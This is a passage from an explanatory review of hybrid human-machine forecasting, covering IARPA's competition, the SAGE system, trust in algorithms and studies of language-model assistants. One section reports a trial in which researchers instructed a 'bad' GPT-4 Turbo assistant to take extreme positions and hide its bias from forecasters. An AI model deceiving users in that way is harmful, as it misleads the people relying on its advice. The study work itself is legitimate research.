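The second trial ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions on politics, conflict, disease, economics and science. Each question had two to five possible answers, and questions stayed open for 87 days on average. All the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes of up to $200.

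SAGE randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three groups. The data group could see news articles and charts of past values. The model group saw the same charts with an ARIMA prediction added. The adjustable group could also switch models, change the period of data a model was fitted to, or set the centre and spread of the prediction themselves. Charts and predictions were available for only 177 of the 398 questions, so on most questions the three groups had much the same information.

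For the control group, the competition's testing team recruited 538 people from the same pool and had them forecast on a different website, with no charts or predictions. Random assignment within one website protects comparisons among SAGE's three groups, but comparisons with the control group also reflect any other differences between the two websites.

### Counting a model as eight people

SAGE combined human forecasts much as the Good Judgment Project had, keeping only the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question. It also gave more weight to people who revised their forecasts in small steps and to people who wrote longer explanations with more sources and figures.

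To weigh models against people in the formula, the team first gave a model a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. It later counted a model as several extra people of average skill. In the most accurate version, a time-series model counted as eight people, and the cruder models that SAGE used for other questions counted as four.

Suppose a time-series model gives an event 30% and everyone in the crowd gives it 60%. If the forecasters are all of average skill, the combined forecast is

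(8 × 30% + n × 60%) / (8 + n),

where n is the number of people with a current forecast. With two people this is 36%, with eight it is 45%, and with forty it is 55%. Under the earlier rule it would have been 54% regardless of the number of people. Counting the model as extra people lets it dominate when hardly anyone has answered and fade as the crowd grows. The model also counts for relatively more when the human forecasts are old or come from people with poor records, since those forecasts carry less weight.

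The team also tried machine-learning methods that used features such as the wording of the question and of people's explanations. Most did worse than the simple rule, probably because they, like the complex time-series models, had too few resolved questions to learn from.

### Where SAGE's lead came from

Each team could submit up to 40 official combining methods and 60 experimental ones. SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the control crowd's best official method. This was a small difference of 0.126 standard deviations. The best experimental methods scored 0.3052 for SAGE and 0.3325 for the control crowd, a gap of about 8%.

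These scores are worse than the 0.203 of ACE's ordinary teams, but they are not directly comparable because many questions in this trial had more than two possible answers. On the usual 0-to-2 scale, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly scores 0.50 on a question with two answers and 0.80 on one with five.

SAGE's best method combined forecasts from SAGE's own forecasters with those from the control group, as the rules allowed. It therefore drew on 1,085 people, compared with 538 for the control method. Benjamin and colleagues reran the competition with parts of the system removed to see where SAGE's lead came from.

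| What SAGE's formula combined | Lead over the best control method | Share of the full lead |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control group's and SAGE group's forecasts | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups' forecasts and the models | 0.033 | 100% |

The first row involves no machine predictions. SAGE's formula beat the control's on the same human forecasts, mainly because it extremised less, especially early in the season.

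Adding the models to the formula accounts for only 3% of the lead. This somewhat understates their value because they were added after the formula had already combined more than a thousand people's forecasts. On the questions where SAGE had its strongest model, including model forecasts improved the combined score by about 2% to 3%.

About two-thirds of the lead came from adding SAGE's own forecasters. This gain is hard to interpret because the step doubled the size of the crowd and also brought in many people who had seen charts or model predictions, taken a training course, or received suggestions about which questions to answer. A cleaner test would have added another 547 people who had none of these aids.

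Crowd size alone may not explain the gain. In one of the team's simulations, randomly discarding 38% of the human forecasts raised the Brier score of a plain average only from 0.397 to 0.402, which suggests that doubling a crowd of 538 wouldn't help much either. This may not hold for SAGE, because its formula is not a plain average and people on two different websites may have made less similar mistakes than people on one. The machines could also have contributed more than 3% of the lead by improving people's forecasts, an effect the breakdown doesn't measure.

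### People who saw a model's prediction

The table below gives individual forecasters' scores in the second trial. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted the scores for question difficulty, so that 0 is average and lower is better. A quarter of each group's scores were at least as good as the figure in the last column.

| Group | People | Mean | Median | Best quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
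| Data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Model | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best mean and median, even though its forecasters saw neither charts nor predictions. The differences are small, and the separate platform makes them hard to explain. Still, they mean that SAGE's lead over the control group did not come from having a better typical forecaster.

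Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model predictions helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The top quarter of scores was better in the model group than in the other groups. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw a prediction scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the control group (lower is better).

That conclusion needs some caution because "skilled" here seems to mean people with the best scores in each group, not people who had already proved themselves on other questions. Scores in the model group were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.14 compared with 0.96 to 0.99 in the other groups. A wider spread makes the best quarter look better even if the average stays the same. The model's predictions may therefore have improved some forecasts and worsened others, largely regardless of the forecasters' skill.

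A better test would identify skilled forecasters from earlier questions, then show the prediction to a randomly chosen half of them. This should be feasible because Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found over two tournament seasons that forecasters with good records tend to stay accurate.

The adjustable tools did not help. The team had included them because earlier research suggested that people trust an algorithm more when they can modify it, but forecasters rarely used the controls. The adjustable group had the best mean of SAGE's three groups but did not do well on questions with charts, so its advantage must have come from questions where there was nothing to adjust.

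The best evidence for showing people a model's predictions comes from combined forecasts. On questions with SAGE's strongest model, the combined forecast of people who could see model predictions had a Brier score 6% better than that of people who couldn't. The team had worried that everyone would copy the model, leaving the crowd with less independent knowledge to pool. If this happened, the harm was smaller than the benefit.

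But the 6% was not statistically significant, and neither was any other single effect of the models. Some of it could come from crowd size, since 357 of SAGE's forecasters were in groups with predictions and 190 were not. Predictions had seemed slightly harmful in the first trial, when the machine was worse and the groups were less comparable. The two trials suggest that showing people a time-series prediction has a small effect, which is probably helpful when the prediction is good.

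### Models against the crowd, and the cost of bad data

By the second trial, the ARIMA and PHE2 models were both more accurate than the plain average of human forecasts on the 153 questions that all the models answered. They were slightly less accurate than the best formula applied to the data group's forecasts, partly because of a few very bad predictions.

The models and the crowd did well on different questions. The correlation between PHE2's scores and the crowd's was only 0.3, which suggests that a system could gain a lot by using the models on the questions they were good at and people on the rest. SAGE's team looked for features of a question or its data that would predict whether the models or the crowd would do better, but found no clear pattern.

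Towards the end of the trial, the team trained a classifier to predict when a model would beat the crowd. Given one question where the model won and one where the crowd won, it ranked them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was somewhat better, at 69%, at spotting model forecasts that were clearly worse than spreading the probability evenly. That might have been enough to filter out some of the worst predictions, but the experiment ended before the team could try it.

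Bad data were the main cause of poor model forecasts. Some questions used OECD economic statistics or OPEC oil statistics, and both organizations revise their past figures when they release new ones. Other questions needed the software to convert records into monthly counts, and technical faults made some of those counts wrong. A model cannot detect that it has the wrong series, so it can put nearly all its probability on one wrong answer. Such errors occasionally produced an excellent score by luck, but more often they produced a terrible one.

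A question from the first trial about Iraq's oil production in May 2018 shows how this could happen. OPEC published the official figures in monthly PDF reports, which software couldn't easily read, so SAGE used another source, whose figures differed enough to fall within the wrong answer range. Volunteers who saw the resulting prediction had an average Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.11 for volunteers who saw neither chart nor prediction. Other results make it less clear that the prediction misled them. Volunteers who saw only the misleading chart scored 0.07, and paid workers did better with the prediction (0.18) than without it (0.35). Some of these averages come from just five forecasts.

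The team first tried to cover as many questions as possible, even with marginal data. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to cover fewer questions and check the data more carefully. Checking is slow because errors are hard to see in the finished series, so somebody usually has to rebuild it from its source by hand. The team had expected choosing good models to be the difficult part, but getting the right data turned out to be harder.

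### Training people to use models

SAGE randomly assigned its forecasters to take a training course or to read popular articles about forecasting that contained no practical advice. The course took about 30 minutes and used a cartoon story. It covered the same principles of probability as ACE's training, and also explained briefly how each model worked and how to avoid trusting the models too much or too little.

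People who took the course became more accurate than those who read the articles, by 0.56 standard deviations. The team also checked their earlier forecasts to make sure they hadn't been better from the start. The 0.56 isn't comparable to the 0.126 for SAGE's overall lead, because the training figure appears to describe differences between people and the SAGE figure differences between questions.

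People who saw an animated version of the course were significantly more accurate than those who saw the same material as still pictures, and they attempted about 5% more questions.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the lessons about models. ACE's training had improved accuracy without such lessons, and SAGE's course taught probability and models together. To separate their effects, the team would have needed to add a third group that learned only about probability and look at how each group used the predictions.

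### Covering more questions with the same people

Benjamin and colleagues think the main benefit of a hybrid system is that it can handle more questions without more people. To test this, they repeatedly removed random sets of forecasters from the data and recalculated the combined forecast. Accuracy fell as human forecasts became sparser, but it fell less when the combination included the models. This fits the rule of counting a model as eight people, under which the model has little effect on a large crowd's forecast but can supply most of the forecast when only two or three people have answered.

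The test covered only questions for which SAGE had its strongest time-series model. Most questions had no suitable data series, and SAGE's other models either covered very few of these or were inaccurate, so they could not make up for a shortage of human forecasters.

SAGE could also recommend questions to forecasters, who otherwise tended to crowd onto popular ones. It ranked the list of questions separately for each person, based on how well they had done on similar questions, which ones they and people like them had chosen before, and which questions had too few forecasts. Once a popular question had enough forecasts that agreed, SAGE could hide it. After about two months, people who received these personal rankings began to do consistently better than people who saw a standard list, and their Brier scores were eventually about 7% lower.

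The team simulated stricter policies as well, using a plain average of human forecasts with no models and no weighting.

| Policy | Share of forecasts used | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all forecasts | 100% | 0.397 |
| Discard forecasts at random | 62% | 0.402 |
| Regularly drop the worst forecasters | 61% | 0.376 |
| Drop the worst forecasters and cap popular questions | 38% | 0.375 |

The last policy improved accuracy by more than 5% while using just over a third of the forecasts. Almost all of the improvement came from dropping the worst forecasters. Capping popular questions reduced the work without hurting accuracy. Dropping poor forecasters would improve accuracy less with a formula that already gives them little weight, but it would still save the money spent paying them.

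### Other teams and the public contests

SAGE competed against two other research teams. HRL Laboratories announced its system, MATRICS, in *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017). MATRICS would use incentives to keep people involved and working hard. Raytheon BBN Technologies led the other team, whose lead scientist said in an announcement by Raytheon (2018) that the aim was to find the best combination of human and machine analysts.

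USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) lists SAGE's team and BBN as the finalists. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports that the programme improved accuracy by 10% over the human-only baseline, which matches SAGE's lead over the control, but it doesn't give separate scores for the two finalists. The programme ended in May 2020 after nearly three years instead of the planned four.

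IARPA ran public contests alongside both trials. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge* of 2018 gave entrants largely the same questions as the research teams, along with a live feed of the same human forecasts. Entrants wrote software that submitted a forecast every day, and they could add any other data. The baseline combined the human forecasts in the feed using an ACE-style formula.

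Entrants who finished second to fifth could earn a bonus by beating both the baseline and the research teams' best score. IARPA awarded that bonus to the runner-up, an entrant called BEEFERS. The award is weak evidence that an outsider beat the funded teams, because the winner did not receive the first-place bonus, which had the same two conditions. IARPA did not explain in its announcement how the runner-up could have met conditions that the winner failed.

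The prizes from the 2019 contest are more informative. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2* divided a bonus pool among the top five entrants according to how far each had beaten the baseline. The winner received a $36,923 bonus on top of the $33,000 first prize. That bonus is four-thirteenths of a $120,000 pool, and under the rules the pool reached that size only if the winner beat the baseline by at least 20%. The other payments imply improvements of at least 15% for second and third place, 10% for fourth and 5% for fifth.

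The winner's margin was at least twice SAGE's 10%. The comparison is rough because the contest scored 304 questions and SAGE's trial scored 398, and because SAGE had to beat the best of many control methods instead of a single baseline. The best of a large field of entrants will also have had some luck. Still, the entrants had no control over what the people in the feed saw or how those people were trained, so their advantage came entirely from how they used those people's forecasts and what they added to them.

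## When a person and a model together beat the better of the two

SAGE's models added little to a large crowd's forecasts, even though people and models did well on different questions. Forecasters may have used the models' advice badly, or there may have been little to gain even from using it perfectly. Research from 2020 onwards has examined both possibilities and has mostly looked for complementarity, where a person and a machine together beat either alone.

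### Too little trust and too much

People tend to value advice less when it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. In experiments cited by Benjamin and colleagues, people discounted advice when told that it came from an algorithm, even if it was identical to a human adviser's. People also forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err.

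This is a particular problem in forecasting because good probabilities often look like mistakes. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of ten events an 80% chance, on average two of them won't happen, and the model will seem to have been wrong about those two.

People can also trust machines too much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes how people often treat an AI system's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for other information. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites experiments in which people accepted an AI system's bad answers and others in which they rejected its good ones. Telling people to trust machines more, or less, would fix one of these errors and worsen the other. Some researchers have instead asked people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, then let them revise their answer.

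Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how far SAGE's predictions moved the volunteers in its first trial. Volunteers who saw a prediction saw it before they answered, so there was no record of what they would have said without it. Abeliuk and colleagues used the chart-only group, who saw past values but no prediction, as a stand-in. They assumed that

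forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × model's prediction,

and looked for the α that best fitted the forecasts on each question in each period. Suppose the chart-only group averaged 40% and the model gave 70%. If the people who saw the model averaged 43%, α would be 0.9.

The average α was 0.86, which means people gave the model about 14% of the weight. Their forecasts also varied less, with a variance of 0.052 compared with 0.073 in the chart-only group. If everyone moves 14% of the way towards the same number, the variance should fall to 0.86², or 74%, of its former value. It fell to 71%. (This is only a partial check, because the method also uses the spread of forecasts to estimate α.)

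The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have made similar forecasts. That is doubtful in this trial, because the chart-only group did better even on questions without charts. Abeliuk and colleagues reduced the problem by making separate estimates for more and less skilled forecasters. They measured skill on 126 other questions that had no charts or predictions, which makes their comparison more trustworthy than one that picks out the best scores afterwards.

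When the model's prediction did not confirm what forecasters already believed, the more skilled half of them gave it about 15% of the weight and the less skilled half about 7%. A prediction counted as confirming if it was on the same side as the group's own view and more extreme, such as 90% when the group thought 70%. Less skilled forecasters gave confirming predictions about eight percentage points more weight, and more skilled forecasters about four points more, though the evidence for the four-point increase was weak.

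Skilled forecasters were also better at recognising when the model would help. They gave it more weight on questions where it turned out to beat a larger share of the chart-only group, while less skilled forecasters showed no clear sign of doing so. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) likewise found, in a pilot study on the real-money prediction market Polymarket, that the value of working with AI depended on a measurable kind of human ability.

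Volunteers trusted the model a little less after it had done badly on earlier questions, which could be algorithm aversion or a sensible response to a poor record. A weight of 14% on the model was not clearly too low, since SAGE's model was no better than the volunteers in this trial. When Abeliuk and colleagues simulated uniformly higher trust, the losses on questions with poor models outweighed the gains on questions with good ones.

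A question about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018 shows how too much trust in a model can make forecasts less accurate. At first the two groups made similar forecasts. Later, people who saw only the chart moved towards the correct answer, while those who saw the model's prediction stayed closer to that prediction.

### How much there is to gain

Suppose a human and a model forecast the same quantities, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let h be the typical size of the human's errors, measured as the square root of the mean squared error. Let m be the same measure for the model, and r the correlation between the human's errors and the model's. An r of 1 means the two always err in the same direction and in proportion, while an r of 0 means one forecaster's error doesn't help predict the other's.

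A combined forecast that gives the human a weight of w and the model a weight of 1 − w has a mean squared error of

w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm.

The weight that makes this smallest is

w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm).

The bottom of this fraction is positive unless the two forecasters always make identical errors. The human therefore earns a positive weight only if m² is greater than rhm, which is the same as

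r < m/h.

If the person and the model are equally accurate, m/h is 1 and combining them helps unless their errors are perfectly correlated. If the person's errors are twice as large as the model's, combining them helps only if the correlation is below 0.5.

If a model has a root-mean-square error of 0.30 and a person has one of 0.36, their mean squared errors are 0.090 and about 0.130. The most accurate weighted average of their forecasts gives the person a positive weight as long as r, the correlation between their errors, is below 0.30/0.36, or about 0.83.

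| Error correlation | Best weight for the human | Error with the best weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.069 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the person gets more than a third of the weight despite being less accurate, and the combination cuts the model's error by almost a quarter. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the person a weight of −0.29, which would mean moving the forecast away from the person's view. That would gain very little even if the estimates of h, m and r were exact, so it makes sense to use the model alone.

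The table also shows that the exact weight matters little when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.3, a plain average does almost as well as the best combination. The plain average beats the model alone as long as the correlation is below 0.65, but at 0.9 it is clearly worse than the model alone. An organiser with few resolved questions can't estimate the best weight precisely, so it may matter more to find out whether the correlation is high or low.

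For yes-or-no questions, the mean squared error is the 0-to-1 Brier score. Part of each forecaster's error comes from chance in the outcome, which affects both forecasters equally. Two people who each give 50% to a coin flip make identical errors, even if they reasoned differently. Errors measured against outcomes therefore tend to be highly correlated on uncertain questions, and assuming a correlation as low as 0.3 may be optimistic.

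To calculate the best weight, an organiser needs both the size and the direction of each error. SAGE's figure of 0.3 is not enough, because it is a correlation between scores, and scoring squares the errors, which removes their direction. Suppose the model were always ten points too high when the crowd was ten points too low, and twenty too high when the crowd was twenty too low. Their scores would be perfectly correlated, but their errors would have a correlation of −1, and averaging the two forecasts would cancel the errors completely.

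### What happened in 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. The tasks ranged well beyond forecasting and included medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews. The table gives the differences in performance in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

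| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

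On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better partner alone. Results varied greatly between experiments. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations because the better partner was whichever had scored higher in the same experiment, so when the two are about equally good, the combination is compared with the one that got lucky.

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Combinations did significantly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks, but the gain in creation tasks was not itself statistically significant, as only 34 of the 370 results came from those tasks. Answering a forecasting question is closer to a decision task, though writing the analysis behind the forecast may be closer to a creation task.

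The relative ability of the person and the model mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface and the AI system's accuracy the same across several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. SAGE's skilled volunteers fit this explanation. But the same pattern could arise if everyone gave the machine too little weight. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

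If people always give the model 14% of the weight, as SAGE's volunteers did on average, the combined error is 0.105, given the error sizes from the previous example and a correlation of 0.3. That is better than the person's 0.130 but worse than the model's 0.090. If the error sizes are swapped, so that the person is the better forecaster, the same weighting gives an error of 0.077, which beats both. People who made no attempt to tell good advice from bad would therefore produce gains over the better of the two when they were more accurate than the model, and losses when they were less accurate.

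People who keep making only small adjustments to their own forecasts in response to a machine's forecasts will fall further behind the machine as it improves. Their scores may still improve, so comparing them with people who don't have the aid would not reveal the problem.

The two-forecaster formula can understate what people contribute because it applies one weight to every question. Someone who knows that an oil-production series comes from the wrong source can ignore the model on that question and follow it on the rest. They could then improve on the model even if their forecasts deserved no weight on average. But they have to recognise in advance which questions to ignore the model on, and Abeliuk and colleagues found that only the better forecasters showed much ability to do this.

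Many designers have tried to improve these combinations by showing people how confident the AI system is or by explaining its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. They recommend paying more attention to how people and machines divide the work. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. The combinations in those experiments did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better partner, but this is based on only four results and could easily be chance.

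### People choose the cases and a database counts them

In the Human Forest method, people decide which past cases are comparable to the one in question, and a database supplies the base rate for those cases. The National Science Foundation funded a project to test the method from August 2020, and the award's abstract on Grantome explains how the method works.

A forecaster estimating the chance that a cancer treatment will advance from a mid-stage clinical trial might filter a database of past trials by stage, then by type of cancer, then by whether a large company ran them. If 18 of the 60 remaining treatments advanced, the database returns a base rate of 30%. Another forecaster might group treatments by how they act on the body and get 45%. The average of the two is 37.5%.

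Human Forests are named after random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into smaller and smaller groups, and its prediction for a new case is how often the event happened in the group that case falls into. In a random forest, an algorithm chooses how to divide the cases by finding patterns in past data, whereas in a Human Forest people choose and can use knowledge that the database does not contain.

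This arrangement leaves no machine prediction for people to accept or reject. It also spares them the work of finding and counting cases, the task that gave SAGE's machine an advantage on questions about political violence. But choosing a reference class still involves a trade-off, because a narrow class may resemble the new case more closely but has fewer cases, which makes its base rate less reliable. If the true rate is 30%, the typical error from chance alone is about 6 percentage points with 60 past cases and about 20 with five. Combining several people's classes reduces this error only to the extent that they choose different cases.

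The project planned randomised experiments on cancer treatments that would compare Human Forests with random forests, specialists with generalists, and each method alone with the two combined. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on trials of COVID-19 treatments. The random forest is the right comparison because, if an algorithm chooses reference classes as well as people do, people add expense without adding accuracy.

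Clinical trials suit the method because there are many of them and they share features that a database can record. World politics is harder because, even if people choose the reference class, the method still needs a database with enough similar cases to count. An unusual diplomatic crisis may have no such database.

### A second person breaks the tie

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a machine independently answer a yes-or-no question. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

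The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and a machine, except that the second person often has nothing to do. If each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

The first term covers cases where both people would be right, and the second covers cases where they would split and the machine is right. Replacing q with p gives the formula for a majority vote of three people, so the tree beats that vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a typical person.

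It is harder for the tree to beat the machine. The table shows what happens when each person is right 70% of the time.

| Machine alone | Hybrid confirmation tree | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| 75% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 78.4% |

The tree is the best of the three only in the middle row. Two people outvote the machine whenever they agree, so including them helps only if their shared answer is more reliable than the machine's. When two independent people who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, of the time. Once the machine is more accurate than that, its answer should be used alone. If people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is less reliable, and this threshold is lower.

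*The hybrid confirmation tree* tests the method on six existing datasets, two of which are about forecasting. The first contains 1,055 forecasts by 111 people in the data group on 52 yes-or-no questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. These people had not seen the models' predictions, so their judgements were independent of PHE2, the model used as the machine. The second contains 21,302 forecasts by 500 members of the public on 422 ForecastBench questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as the machine.

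The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people by 10.4 percentage points on the competition questions and 4.5 points on ForecastBench. On the competition questions it also needed 28% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majority votes of 15 people in all six datasets.

But the machine alone also beat the tree in all six. In both forecasting datasets, people agreed with one another more than they agreed with the machine, which should have favoured a combination. The machine's greater accuracy outweighed this advantage, so adding human votes made the answers less accurate.

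SAGE's best formula for combining a large crowd's forecasts was slightly more accurate than PHE2, so these results don't show that PHE2 was better than every way of using people. A vote among 15 people of ordinary skill is a much weaker benchmark than that formula.

The comparison also used different cut-offs for people and machines. The researchers counted a person's forecast as "yes" if it was above 50%, but for the machine they chose whichever cut-off made the tree most accurate. Choosing the cut-off on one set of questions and testing it on another gave similar results, so the machine's result was not just a lucky fit to the data. Still, people might also have done better with a cut-off suited to the questions.

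Reducing each forecast to "yes" or "no" also discards most of what a tournament measures. A forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%, although their 0-to-1 Brier scores would be 0.26 and 0.98 if the event fails to happen. The tree's answers are not probabilities, so its accuracy can't be compared with the scores in ACE or SAGE.

The tree makes more sense when a person has to approve each decision, since every final answer has at least one person's support. It also lets an organisation choose which mistakes to risk. With a very low cut-off, the machine answers "yes" to almost everything, so the final answer is "no" only if both people say so. That produces more false alarms but fewer missed events, which may suit a warning system. A very high cut-off has the opposite effect.

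## 2023 to 2026: language models as assistants and as members of the crowd

SAGE had a suitable data series for fewer than half of its questions. A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and replies in text, can attempt any question a person can. Forecasters can also ask it for evidence, argue with it or have it criticise their reasoning, which they could not do with a chart.

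### A good assistant and a bad one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues report a randomised trial of such assistants. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded those who failed an attention check or never used the assistant, which left 991. Each person forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead and could exchange up to 25 messages with an assistant.

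The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models, with instructions to start from base rates, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range. The bad assistant was the same model with instructions to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no doubt and hide its bias. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to make forecasts.

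The forecasts were numbers rather than probabilities, so the researchers did not use Brier scores for them. They measured how far each forecast was from the true value, capped the most extreme errors, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, so lower scores are better.

| Question | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
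| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The good assistant cut the average error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, but the difference was not significant. One question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, had a large effect on this result. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate, which measures the network's computing power, with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast among users of the bad assistant was five orders of magnitude higher, and so closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant cut the error by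 41% and the bad one by 29%, and the good one was significantly better. That ranking needs a new test, because the researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data.

### Why bad advice helped

Even without the hash rate question, a model instructed to mislead people made them considerably more accurate on average. But when the researchers asked both assistants directly for forecasts, the misleading one was further from the truth than the good one on all six questions. Its errors ranged from 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the good assistant.

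Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The trial can't confirm this because the control group's model was weaker and also gave no forecasts. Giving another group GPT-4 Turbo with instructions not to forecast would have separated the value of the conversation from the value of the forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the trial does not isolate the mechanism.

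A simpler explanation is that many participants didn't know the right order of magnitude. Few people know, for example, how many commercial flights operate on a given day. The bad assistant's forecast was 46% too high, but it would still help someone who would otherwise have guessed ten times the real number. Before the researchers capped the errors, the groups' averages on some questions differed by up to a factor of a thousand. In their plots, most of the bad assistant's advantage came from fewer forecasts at the cap.

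The medians fit this explanation too. With the hash rate excluded, the median-based error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. So the bad assistant improved the average but made the median much worse, as one would expect if it prevented wild guesses and made reasonable ones worse.

If this is right, the gains may not carry over to questions about probabilities. A probability forecast can't be off by a factor of a thousand in the way a guess at a hash rate can, so a rough figure from an assistant has fewer large errors to prevent.

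The trial also doesn't show whether the assistants helped compared with having no assistant, because everyone, including the control group, had a chatbot. The researchers chose this design so that all groups would engage with the task to a similar degree. They think language models are unlikely to harm forecasters overall, but acknowledge that the trial doesn't test this. The trial also doesn't compare the assisted forecasters' accuracy with that of the good assistant alone.

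### Weaker forecasters and diversity of opinion

In several other kinds of work, language models have helped weaker performers most. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for the same pattern in forecasting but found almost exactly equal gains for more and less skilled forecasters.

This is weak evidence that more and less skilled forecasters benefit equally, because the trial barely measured skill. The researchers ranked people by how well they forecast three yes-or-no questions, such as whether Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the US House of Representatives by the end of the year, and how well they predicted other people's answers. In the control group, the more skilled half had errors only 0.06 lower than the less skilled half, and the difference was not significant.

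Like SAGE's team, the researchers worried that shared advice would make a crowd less diverse. They tested this using each group's median forecasts, and the result again depended on whether the hash rate question was included. With all six questions, the median-based errors were 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 for the good assistant and 0.41 for the bad one. Without the hash rate question, the bad assistant had the largest error of the three.

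It is unclear how much these figures show about diversity. The paper presents them as a test of each group's median forecast, but its description could also fit the median of individual errors. If they measure the error of the median forecast, the bad assistant nearly doubled the crowd's error on the other five questions while reducing the average person's error. Shared bad advice could well cause that pattern. The good assistant did no visible harm on either set of questions.

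### When the model sees the crowd's forecast

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reversed the roles and gave human forecasts to language models. They used 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from October 2023 to January 2024, with 925 human participants. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

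In the first part of the study, twelve models worked without human help. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median human forecast. (All Brier scores in this section use the 0-to-1 version.) The difference was not statistically significant, but with 31 questions the study could only rule out differences of about 0.08 or more. The models' forecasts were also too high on average, at 57%, when only 45% of the events happened.

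GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the pool of all twelve models. Most of the other eleven were much weaker. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes later research which found that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so pooling only those models may not help much either.

In the second part, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, then received the human median and could revise. The prompt included a warning that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

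| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

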